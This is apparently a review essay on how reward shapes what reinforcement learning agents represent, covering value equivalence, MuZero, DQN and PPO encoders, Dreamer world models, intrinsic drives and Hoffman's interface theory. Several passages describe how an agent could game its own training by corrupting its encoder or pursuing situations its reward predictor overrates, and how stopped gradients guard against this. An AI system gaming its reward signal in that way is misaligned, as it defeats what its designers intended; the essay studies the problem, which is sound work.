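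$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ supplies the action $A$, the model supplies the next state $S'$, and $v$ is any function that gives each state a value. The result is a new value for $s$, made up of the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if their updates agree:

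$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad\text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\; v \in \mathcal{V}$$

If a ball goes left half the time and right half the time, and the only function in $\mathcal{V}$ gives every place a value of 5, then a model in which the ball always goes left gives the correct average value. A second function that gives 2 to the left, 5 to the middle and 8 to the right rules out this model, because the model gives 2 and the true average is 5. A model in which the ball always goes to the middle still gives the correct averages, although the ball never goes there. A third function that gives 1 to the middle and 0 elsewhere rules out that model too. With three places, three independent functions rule out everything except the true probabilities.

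Grimm and colleagues prove the general result. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and with enough of both, the set contains nothing but the true model, provided the agent is able to represent it. If the rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of dimension at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\bigl(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\bigr)$$

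where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the two-by-two grid with four independent policies, the bound is 32 with two functions, 16 with three and 0 with four. An agent with few purposes can thus do well with a model that is mostly wrong, and an agent with many can't, a point that theorems about agents with many goals develop further.

The always-middle model does more than select what to represent, because it predicts the wrong destination for the ball. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of learning as a "task-relevant misspecification", in which the model gets values right even where it gets observations wrong. The error isn't biased toward better outcomes, because the predicted destination has to be worth exactly as much as the true average, so a model gains nothing by predicting somewhere better.

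Accepting such errors can even help an agent get more reward. Grimm and colleagues collected data from random play in small tasks, including catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart, and limited how complex the learned model could be. Agents that planned with value-equivalent models generally got more reward than agents whose models were trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The advantage was largest under the tightest limits, where a model trained to predict everything uses capacity on details that don't affect the return.

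### What MuZero's model captures

MuZero, a DeepMind program, applies this idea on a large scale. It set records on Atari games and matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero looks ahead using a world model it has learned, whereas AlphaZero used the true rules of the game.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's parts. The encoder is followed by a dynamics function, which takes a representation and an action and produces the next representation and a predicted reward. A third function estimates the value and a policy from any representation, whether it came from the encoder or the dynamics function. Before each move, MuZero uses all three to search through possible sequences of actions.

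During training, MuZero runs its model through the actions from a stretch of recorded play. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, and the predicted value with a return made up of several real rewards and a later estimate from the search. It also compares the predicted policy with how often the search tried each action. Training never compares the imagined representation with the screen that came next. By contrast, Dreamer, another agent with a world model, learns partly by reconstructing its observations.

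*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a slightly simplified version of MuZero's training error also reduces the model's error about the long-run value of MuZero's own policy. This guarantee covers MuZero's current policy, but MuZero also needs to evaluate other policies to improve by planning.

He and colleagues tested how far ahead the model could predict rewards accurately. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were almost perfect, but errors grew steadily the further ahead the model predicted, even within the five or ten steps it had been trained to predict.

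Errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent later learned. An agent can't discover a better policy by planning if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

In a further test, He and colleagues removed the value function from the search, so that only the world model could help, and let it try actions freely instead of following the learned policy's suggestions. This search worked with the true rules of the task. With MuZero's model, it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the policy's suggestions helped, partly because they kept the search to actions whose outcomes the model could predict accurately.

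He and colleagues suspect that the model may help mainly by providing a richer representation for estimating values and actions, and less by enabling planning. Their results also show reward shaping the representation in two ways at once. The training error directly selects for features that predict reward, value and policy, while the policy has an indirect effect by determining which experiences the model is trained on. He and colleagues didn't run the same tests on a model trained to predict observations, so it's unclear how much of the narrowness comes from each. Any learned model would probably be worse at predicting the results of actions that were rare in its training data.

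### One maze and two groupings

The two-door example predicts that value learning and policy learning should produce different representations of the same task. Halvagal and colleagues tested this in a maze modelled on one that neuroscientists built for mice, where six two-way choices lead to a goal with a reward of 1.

Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN, the value-learning method used by the Atari agent, and another with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes rewarded actions more likely and uses a critic to judge them. Both networks learned to solve the maze from the same top-down pictures, and their encoders had the same layers. They then measured how similarly each network represented every pair of positions.

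DQN responded similarly to positions that are equivalent under a homomorphism of the maze, and showed little extra similarity between positions with the same best action. PPO produced the opposite pattern. Its actor and critic shared an encoder, but the actor's signal evidently dominated the encoder's training, and the critic's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's.

Halvagal and colleagues measured how much the two groupings overlap, since a large overlap would make the contrast between them less meaningful. Only 2.4% of all pairs of positions are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric. The overlap therefore explains the slight similarity DQN showed between positions with the same best action, but it can't explain the strong similarity PPO showed.

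DQN and PPO also learn from different data, which might explain the difference in their representations. DQN reuses stored play, while PPO uses only fresh play from its current policy. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from fresh play like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four choices, added rewards for progress, and retrained the other two networks there for comparison. SARSA's representations resembled DQN's, which is good evidence that what the network learns to output matters more here than how the agent collects its data.

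It is less clear that DQN learned the symmetry itself. Symmetric positions in this maze also have equal value, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the value function coincides with the homomorphism. The network may have grouped positions only by expected reward. That would still differ from what PPO selected, but it would be less sophisticated than the word "homomorphism" suggests.

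The same result appeared in weaker form in Cart Pole and Pong. Neither task has a known exact reduction, so Halvagal and colleagues compared states with their mirror images, left-right in Cart Pole and top-bottom in Pong. Only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs, and in Pong the difference was slight. In Cart Pole, both networks grouped states by action, so a value learner doesn't always ignore the best action.

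### Does the grouping matter for a new task?

Two networks that score equally on one task may not be equally prepared for another. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong), then replaced the output layer and trained them for 20 million steps on another of the three. They expected DQN to benefit more because all three games have mirror symmetry, whereas knowing which screens require the same button press in one game helps little in another.

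DQN scored higher with pretraining than from scratch in five of the six game pairings, though one of those gains was negligible. PPO did so in only one. DQN's best result was on Breakout after pretraining on Space Invaders, where it averaged 5.5, compared with 4.2 from scratch. Its worst was on Pong after pretraining on Space Invaders, where it averaged 5.9, compared with 11.8 from scratch.

Halvagal and colleagues attribute that failure to the direction of the symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. But the direction also differs between Breakout and Pong, and DQN gained from pretraining on either of those games before moving to the other. It also gained when moving from Pong to Space Invaders. The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that symmetry drives transfer, because each condition had three runs and many gains were no larger than the variation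 between runs. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and propose, as a better test, training PPO with an extra error term that makes it represent symmetric states alike.

They also gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, text descriptions of a smaller maze in six formats and asked it to find the way to the goal. In all six, the model formed similar representations of positions that had the same best action. Symmetric positions had more similar representations than other positions at the same depth only when the format made the maze's structure visible, most clearly in a tree diagram drawn with text characters.

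The result shows that a single network with fixed weights can group the same positions either way, depending on how its input presents them. It doesn't show how reward changes an encoder, because no one had trained the model on this maze.

### What the actor and the critic each keep

PPO's shared encoder has to serve both an actor and a critic. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate encoders to find out what each would learn alone.

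The motivating example is an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line. It has to accept good parts and reject defective ones, and accepting a defective part ends the run. The smallest representation that lets the actor choose correctly has only two values, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs a different value for each possible return, which depends on how many parts remain. The actor can't tell from that number whether the current part is defective, so if it used only the critic's smallest representation, it would do best to reject every part to keep the run from ending early.

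Garcin and colleagues measured what real encoders keep by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two quantities are independent. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, and compared separate encoders with a shared one. For PPO, the changes were as follows.

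| Information in the representation | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the return from here | +37% | +41% |
| which action links two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's encoder kept information about the effects of the agent's actions and lost nearly everything that linked one moment with the next. The critic's encoder did the reverse, which makes sense because the value of one moment depends on the value of the next. Agents with separate encoders also outscored agents that had a shared encoder and four times as many weights, so the improvement came not only from added capacity.

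Part of the benefit may come from what the actor no longer represents. An actor that recognises individual training levels can memorise what to do in each and then fail on new ones. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between its average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ reflects the range of possible returns, and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the actor's representation holds about the level. Less information about the level means a tighter limit on the gap, as does training on more levels. The critic, in contrast, benefits from recognising the level, because the return depends on what the rest of that level contains.

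The second row of the table shows that the actor's representation held 37% more information about returns once the encoders were separate, even though the critic's error could no longer change the actor's weights. The actor's updates still used the critic's estimates. Either these estimates had trained the actor's encoder to extract more information about returns, or they had changed the policy so that the agent visited places where such information was easier to find.

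To decide between these explanations, Garcin and colleagues calculated what fraction of the information about returns in the observations the actor's encoder extracted. This fraction hardly changed, but the observations contained more of this information than before. So, at least for PPO, the critic shaped the actor's perception indirectly, by changing the data.

### Predicting reward and pursuing it

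An older paper, *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021), compared reward with a wider range of training signals. It trained eight kinds of network with the same architecture on images seen by a virtual rat-like animal. The animal had four tasks, including climbing out of a bowl and finding orbs in a maze. One network was the visual encoder of the agent that controlled the animal's body, and it learned from reward. Four others learned from labels, predicting the immediate reward, the task, the animal's orientation or all three. The remaining three learned without labels, two by reconstructing images and one by judging whether two images were consecutive.

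The reinforcement learning network differed most from the rest. Each of its units responded to fewer images, and it took 22 independent components to account for 85% of the variation in its final layer's activity, compared with between about 1 and 11 for the other trained networks. Untrained networks also had high-dimensional activity in that layer, so the other kinds of training had apparently compressed the representation more than reinforcement learning had.

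An obvious explanation is that the agent controlled its body through 38 numbers at a time. Lindsay and colleagues tested this by training networks to copy the agent's actions. A network given only images did badly, and one also given the body's position learned to ignore the images. But the agent needed vision to tell its tasks apart and succeed at them, so Lindsay and colleagues concluded that its visual encoder mainly served longer-term goals, through the memory networks after it. The agent's second recorded layer was also the best overall match for activity in five visual areas of the mouse brain, though some individual networks trained on consecutive images matched particular areas better.

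These comparisons rest on a single reinforcement learning network, whereas Lindsay and colleagues trained three copies of each of the others. Even so, the network trained only to predict immediate reward differed greatly from the one trained to earn reward. It needed about 1.3 components in its final layer, the fewest of all, while the other needed 22, although both learned from the same rewards in the same four tasks. "Trained on reward" is therefore too coarse a description to predict what a network will represent. It matters whether the network is trained to predict the next reward, estimate the value of each action or choose the best action, and which parts of the world its policy leads it to see.

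## How can perception be trained without reward, and does reward still get in?

An encoder trained on reward tends to keep what one task needs, so researchers have tried training it on something else and using reward to train only the parts that come after it. Some encoders learn to recognise which moments belong together, and others learn to reconstruct what the agent observes and predict what comes next. Agents with either kind of encoder can match end-to-end reinforcement learning on many tasks, and sometimes beat it. Reward still affects what these encoders learn. Sometimes they are trained to predict it, and it nearly always affects them through the data the agent collects.

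### Telling moments apart

Stooke and colleagues train their encoder on a matching task they call Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC). For each screen in a batch of recorded play, the network has to pick out the screen that came shortly afterwards (three steps later in the Atari games) from a set that also contains the later screens for the rest of the batch.

The encoder turns the first screen into a short code, and a small extra network adjusts that code towards what should come next. A second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, produces codes for the later screens. Stooke and colleagues also shift images by a few pixels at random, which makes it harder to match screens by exact pixel positions. Every pairing gets a score $l$, and training lowers

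$$-\log \frac{\exp l_{i,i+}}{\sum_{j} \exp l_{i,j+}}$$

where $l_{i,i+}$ is the score of screen $i$ with its true successor and the sum runs over all the candidates. If there are three candidates, and the right one scores 2 while the others score 0, the error is 0.24. An encoder that gave every screen the same code would score all three equally, for an error of 1.10, so ignoring the image doesn't pay.

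The formula used to train the encoder contains no reward, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent a lost ball as safe. The policy still learns from reward, but a stopped gradient prevents that learning from changing the encoder.

On six simulated robot tasks, agents with this encoder roughly matched or outscored end-to-end agents. Training the encoder separately helped most where rewards were rare. In a three-dimensional game of laser tag, an untrained agent hardly ever tags an opponent, and the end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero. But opponents are often in view, so ATC could learn to represent them before the agent had scored.

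Atari was harder for ATC, which performed as well as end-to-end training in five of eight games but fell clearly behind in Breakout and Space Invaders. Stooke and colleagues compared which parts of the Breakout screen most strongly activated different encoders. A poor ATC encoder responded mainly to the paddle, while a better one responded near the ball, as the end-to-end encoder did. The paddle's position is often enough to tell two screens apart, so an encoder can do well at matching without following the ball. Adding neighbouring moments to each batch made the matching harder and improved play in Breakout.

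Most of the encoders that Stooke and colleagues trained on recordings picked the right match more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy didn't correlate strongly with how well agents later played. High accuracy on the matching task therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder has kept the information a task needs. Reward isn't a perfect guide either, since in some games the encoders trained end to end with reward also responded to the score display, which the ATC encoders ignored.

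*CURL* used a similar matching task, but with two random crops of the same images instead of an earlier and a later screen. When the critic's gradient did not reach the image-processing layers, the agent still learned to perform almost optimally on most of the robot tasks tested. The main exception was making a simulated cheetah run, where the agent did much worse than the version in which reward could train every layer.

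This looks like a weakness of the substitute, because Stooke and colleagues' ATC encoder did as well as end-to-end training on the same cheetah task without any reward gradient. They had to train it twice as often as on the other tasks. ATC also matches observations across time, which may help with a body in motion, but no experiment separated this effect from that of the extra training.

An encoder that doesn't depend on reward might also serve several tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained one on recordings from four robot tasks, froze it, and found that agents using it learned four other tasks at least as well as agents trained end to end. A single encoder for eight Atari games did worse than separate encoders in three of them. Widening it recovered part of the loss, so some of the problem was that an encoder with limited capacity has to leave something out, even when it is trained without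 reward.

### Dreamer's world model

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), from the same year as ATC and *CURL*, introduced DreamerV2, which trains a whole world model and then learns to act inside it. DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari games this way.

At each step, a recurrent network updates a memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous representation and the last action. The encoder combines this memory with the new image $x_t$ to produce the representation $z_t$. A separate network predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone. Three other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image, predict the reward $r_t$ and predict whether the game is about to end. In Breakout, the memory can carry the ball's direction from one screen to the next, so DreamerV2 can take in one image at a time,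 while the original Atari network needed four.

All these parts train together to lower

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(\gamma_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first three terms are the errors in reconstructing the image, predicting the reward and predicting the discount factor $\gamma_t$, which is zero at the end of a game. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's output $q$, computed with the image, differs from the prediction $p$ made without it. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.1 for Atari.

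Training can reduce the last term by making the predictor better at predicting the representation or by making the encoder drop details that are hard to predict. Hafner and colleagues put 80% of the weight on improving the predictor, because it is poor early in training and the encoder would otherwise simplify its representations to match the poor predictions. The other 20% still trains the encoder to drop unpredictable details, whether or not they matter for reward.

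The actor and critic then learn from imagined play. The world model starts from the representation of a real moment and runs forward for 15 steps without producing any images. At each step, the actor chooses an action, the reward predictor predicts the reward, and the critic estimates the rewards that will follow. Over a full training run, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states but only 50 million real inputs. The world model stays fixed during this part of training, so training the actor and critic doesn't change the representation.

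In DreamerV2, the signal to maximise reward stops at the actor and does not reach the encoder. This is close to the arrangement Byrnes recommends for brains. The rewards in imagined play are internal, so an actor that could adjust the encoder could raise them by making every situation look rewarding.

Reward affects the encoder only as a prediction target. The reward term in the loss equals half the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward, plus a constant. The actual rewards come from the game, which the encoder can't control, so this error discourages misperception, as the school's letter did in the grades example.

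The actor can still learn to seek imagined situations where the reward predictor overestimates the reward. When it tries the same thing in the real game, it doesn't get the predicted reward, and the new data correct the predictor.

### Blocking one signal at a time

Hafner and colleagues tested which of these errors the representation depends on by stopping the gradient from either the image reconstruction or the reward prediction before it reached the representation. They compared the results with the full agent on all 55 games, counting a difference of less than 5% as a tie.

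Stopping the image gradient lowered the score in 51 games, raised it in 3 and left 1 tied. Stopping the reward gradient lowered the score in 22, raised it in 15 and left 18 tied. In the first two columns of the table, a score of 1 matches a professional games tester. In the last column, 1 matches the human world record, and each game's score is capped at 1.

| Version | Median | Mean | Capped mean, record = 1 |
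|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradient | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| No image gradient | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Without the reward gradient, only the ordinary mean changed much, falling to 6.18. Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games in which the human tester did badly dominate that average. Removing layer normalisation, which stabilises training, lowered the mean to 5.95 while barely affecting the other two measures, so the drop to 6.18 is weak evidence that the reward gradient matters. Scores improved in 15 games without the reward gradient, and Hafner and colleagues suggest this may be because representations less tied to past rewards generalise better to new situations.

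The collapse without images doesn't show that reward is a poor training signal in general. With the image gradient blocked, the encoder learned only from immediate rewards and the ends of games, because it still received no gradient from the actor or critic. In most games, the reward is zero at most moments. The network that Lindsay and colleagues trained to predict only immediate reward also had an unusually simple representation. MuZero's encoder also learns without reconstructing images, but it is trained to predict long-run values and a policy as well as rewards.

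In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested the next version, DreamerV3, somewhat more broadly, on more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. It became the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Its world model has the same main parts, but the critic also trains on real recorded play, at a weight of 0.3. Errors in predicting long-run value, as well as immediate reward, can therefore change the representation.

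The preprint of that paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), describes the matching experiment on 14 tasks. One version of the agent blocked the reward and value gradients together, and another blocked the reconstruction gradient. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. This experiment adds to the DreamerV2 result by removing the gradient from long-run value as well as immediate reward, and by using tasks from several domains.

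Both experiments measured scores but didn't examine what the representations contained. It is therefore safer to conclude that these agents can act well when reward has little direct influence on their representations than to conclude that reward doesn't affect what they represent.

### Training on video first

If most of an agent's learning consists of predicting observations, it could do that part before it has any task. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns to predict observations before it learns a task. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, without playing the game during training, although getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

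Its encoder, called a tokenizer, is trained first. The tokenizer compresses each video frame, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from the compressed version. During training, up to 90% of an image's patches are missing, so the tokenizer has to infer what was there. This stage uses no reward, and the tokenizer's weights stay fixed afterward.

A second network, a transformer, then learns to predict the tokenizer's representations from earlier ones and the player's actions. Much of the video can lack a record of those actions, because the model can learn what the controls do from a small number of labelled recordings.

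Reward comes in at the next stage, where the transformer also learns to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings for a given task. Errors in predicting rewards can change the transformer but not the tokenizer. To preserve what the model has already learned, Hafner and colleagues keep training it on video prediction at the same time. They also let information flow from the rest of the model to the part that receives the task, but not back. Telling the agent to look for diamonds therefore doesn't directly change what the model predicts will appear.

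Finally, the agent practises in imagination, and only the policy and the value estimate change. Hafner and colleagues found that updating the whole transformer at this stage as well helped slightly but took more computation. They also had to keep training it on video and reward prediction throughout, or it would have lost those abilities. In that version, the signal to maximise reward can reach the model that computes the reward, so protecting that model depends on the prediction errors instead of on frozen weights.

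Dreamer 4 also lacks one of DreamerV2's safeguards because it doesn't play the real game during training. If its reward predictor overrates an imagined situation, the actor may learn to pursue that situation, and no failed attempt in the real game will correct the mistake.

### The price of reconstructing everything

Reconstruction gives every pixel equal weight, whether or not it is useful to the agent. DreamerV2 shrinks the screen to 64 by 64, or 4,096 pixels, and its image error is half the sum of the squared pixel errors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a background that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere adds about 20.5 to the error, while leaving out a ball that fills a single pixel adds at most 0.5. Fixing the background therefore reduces the error about forty times as much as restoring the ball.

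Something like this may have happened in Video Pinball, the clear exception to DreamerV2's good results against other agents. The ball occupies only one pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction error was too weak a signal for the encoder to learn to represent it. The same arithmetic may partly explain why the reward gradient mattered so little in their experiment. A reward prediction that is wrong by 1 also adds only 0.5 to the loss, which is small next to the error from thousands of pixels.

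*FOCUS*, a 2025 paper on world models for robot arms, found a similar problem with small objects. When Dreamer reconstructed scenes containing a can or a banana, the object often came out as a cloudy patch, especially if it didn't stand out much from the background. *FOCUS* instead gives the world model a separate part of its representation for each object, and its reconstructions were sharper. But this introduces another form of selection, because someone has to decide which objects are worth representing.

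DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 deal with part of the problem by balancing the errors. Earlier world models needed stronger pressure towards simple representations in visually complex scenes, where much of the detail is irrelevant, and weaker pressure in simple games, where single pixels matter. DreamerV3 switches this pressure off once a representation is predictable enough, so it can use the same settings for both. Dreamer 4 divides each error by its recent typical size before adding them up, so the error over thousands of pixels doesn't automatically outweigh the error in a single number.

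A more radical remedy is to stop reconstructing images and predict representations instead. The danger is that a constant representation is perfectly predictable, so training could drive the encoder to ignore its input. ATC avoided this by contrasting different screens. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared DreamerV3 with two models that avoid it differently. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's next output from past representations and actions, and R2-Dreamer matches the world model's current state to the encoder's current output. Both use the error

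$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + 0.0005 \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between feature $i$ of the prediction and feature $j$ of the target. The first sum rewards features that agree with their targets while varying from one moment to the next. The second penalises features that duplicate one another. With 1,000 features, a constant representation would cost 1,000, a thousand copies of one accurate feature about 500, and a thousand accurate, unrelated features nothing.

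Keller and colleagues found that, with a simulated two-legged walker, R2-Dreamer did well when the agent received readings from the body's joints, while reconstruction did particularly well when the agent saw only images. This is roughly the reverse of what one might expect from models like R2-Dreamer, since images contain the most irrelevant detail. Reconstruction also did best in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools.

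These environments may not put reconstruction at much of a disadvantage. The standard walker moves against a plain background, and most of the map tiles on the Craftax screen matter to the player. A street scene might give a different result. The three models also differ in their extra networks and in how they weight their errors, so Keller and colleagues treat this as a comparison of complete designs rather than a test of reconstruction alone.

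### What a stopped gradient leaves open

Suppose a purely predictive encoder can store only one number. A ball moves in the left room of a house, and a lamp changes brightness in the right room. The ball's position and the lamp's brightness each have a variance of 1. If the encoder omits one of them, the decoder can only output its average, so the expected squared error is 1 whenever the agent is in the room with the omitted quantity. If the agent spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the left room, the average error is $1 - p$ when the encoder stores the ball's position and $p$ when it stores the lamp's brightness.

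An agent with no preference spends half its time in each room, so encoding the ball and encoding the lamp give the same error. If reward draws the agent to the left room for 80% of the time, encoding the ball gives an error of 0.2 and encoding the lamp 0.8, so the encoder learns to keep the ball. If the reward were in the right room instead, the same encoder, trained on the same error measure, would learn to keep the lamp. The encoder receives no gradient from reward in either case, so reward affects which feature it keeps only through the data.

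The same route can cause distortion. Suppose the agent earns reward for finding crates, and a dim shape in the distance is equally likely to be a crate or a rock. The policy learns to go where crates are common, and 90% of the dim shapes there are crates. A model that uses its past data to fill in what it can't see will learn to treat a dim shape as a crate with 90% confidence, which is accurate where the agent usually goes but much too high elsewhere.

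This error would come from a biased sample, though from outside it would look like wishful perception, since the agent sees crates where it would like them to be. Training the model for long enough on data from elsewhere would correct it. More data might not correct an encoder trained directly on reward to see crates, because it would also bring more chances to earn reward by misperceiving.

### Exploring without a task

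Keller and colleagues' main experiment isolates this influence of data better than most. They used 24 task-independent internal rewards, or intrinsic drives, to train agents to explore. Nine are for curiosity, given for instance when the next representation is hard to predict. Four are for visiting rarely seen situations. Eleven are for competence, meaning that the agent's actions or skills have clearly distinguishable results.

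All these rewards depend on the agent's own representations, so they would be easy to corrupt if they could train the world model directly. The model could increase a curiosity reward by making its representations erratic. It could increase a reward for distinguishable skills by representing two skills as different even when the body moved the same way in both.

Keller and colleagues therefore stopped the gradient between each drive and the world model's memory $h_t$:

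$$\phi_t = f(\mathrm{sg}(h_t)), \qquad r_t^{\text{int}} = g(\phi_t, a_t, \phi_{t+1})$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stopped gradient, $f$ turns the memory into features, and $g$ computes the reward from those features and the action $a_t$. Some drives also use a longer memory or a chosen skill. A separate network learned to predict the task's reward, again with its gradient stopped, and Keller and colleagues switched off the value error that normally trains DreamerV3's representation. A drive could then change the world model only by changing the agent's actions, and therefore the data the model learned from.

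After exploration, a new actor and critic learned the task entirely inside the world model. On 25 simulated body-control tasks with joint readings as input, several drives produced models good enough for the new actor to match an agent trained on the task's reward from the start. In Craftax, after 5 million steps of exploration, the best drive led to 51% of the reward-trained agent's score, and many of the drives based on rare situations or competence did no better than random exploration.

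For any one design of world model, the agents learned from the same prediction errors, so these differences come from the experience that each drive collected. The representation doesn't account for all of them, because the new actor also practises from situations in the stored play, and the reward predictor learns from the rewards recorded there. Even with an excellent encoder, an agent that never came across a stone pickaxe would lack a reason to make one and a place to practise from. Keller and colleagues measured control and didn't probe the representations for particular features.

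They also compared the drives with an agent that had been rewarded for a single task. The simulated walker can stand, walk or run with the same body. One agent explored while learning to stand, and the others explored the same environment under their own drives. New actors then learned all three tasks inside each world model. Keller and colleagues scored each drive by

$$100 \times \frac{J_{\text{drive}} - J_{\text{stand}}}{J_{\text{task}}}$$

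where $J_{\text{drive}}$ and $J_{\text{stand}}$ are the returns that the two models supported on the new task, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the return of an agent trained on that task directly, about 944 for walking and 553 for running. If a drive's model supported a return of 400 at running and the standing agent's model 200, the gain would be about 36.

Curiosity did best on this measure. With images, the competence drives fell far behind, while curiosity and the search for rare situations still did well. Control using the best models was as good, or nearly as good, as that of agents trained on each task.

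This comparison is harder to interpret than the one among the drives because, in Keller and colleagues' reward-trained agents, errors in predicting reward and value also update the world model directly. The standing agent's model may therefore differ both because it saw a narrower range of movement and because reward trained its representation. Training the standing agent without letting these errors update its world model would separate the two effects.

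In a further test, Keller and colleagues took the world models learned through exploration and trained each one further on a new task, now letting reward change the model. In Craftax, the largest gain came from a drive called Never Give Up, which multiplies how new a situation is within the current stretch of play by how new it is over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps on the task, the agent that had explored with this drive scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8.

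That makes practice on the task about six times as efficient, not counting the 5 million steps of exploration beforehand. When those are included, learning a single task from scratch took fewer steps. Exploration without a task is more useful when several tasks can share the resulting model, or when rewards are too rare to learn from at the start.

A model can also support only a limited range of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, one curiosity drive produced a model that let a robot arm open a microwave every time. But none of the 24 drives led to an arm that could open the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with a burner control, at a rate of 20%. Keller and colleagues didn't establish whether the arm explored those parts of the kitchen too little or the model failed to learn from the observations collected there.

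## When do an agent's goals require accurate perception?

Prediction errors correct an encoder wherever it represents the world wrongly, but success and failure correct it only where a mistake makes the agent less successful. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, infers that an agent selected purely for success will see how useful things are instead of how they are. Other researchers have proved that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its world works. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hoffman's models have one goal at a time and the proofs assume many.

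### Seeing value instead of quantity

According to Hoffman's interface theory of perception, evolution gave people perception that works like a computer desktop. Two icons can sit in the same folder while their data lie far apart on the disk, and the desktop is useful because it hides where the data are stored. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that natural selection depends only on fitness, and that fitness depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. For example, the same meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one.

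Value and quantity differ most clearly when an animal needs a moderate amount of something. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) describe a frog whose eggs hatch only if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. Suppose salinity runs from 1 to 11, all levels are equally common, and a pool's value for laying eggs at each level, in order, is 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees pools in only two colours and can always find a pool of either colour.

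If levels 1 to 5 look red and levels 6 to 11 look green, a red pool is worth 9.2 on average and a green one 11, so the frog chooses green. If levels 4 to 8 look green and both extremes look red, a green pool is worth 17.6 on average and a red one 4. This second frog does much better, although it can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated the evolution of such agents, perception that grouped things by value became dominant, and perception that kept their true order almost died out.

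In both cases, reward has selected what the frog represents without distorting it. To the second frog, red means "too fresh or too salty", which is true. Examples like this can't support Hoffman's further suggestion that space and time may be part of the interface, because they assume a real salinity that perception groups in one way or another.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an animal must choose between options it knows only through its senses. It also knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each sensation, and what each state is worth.

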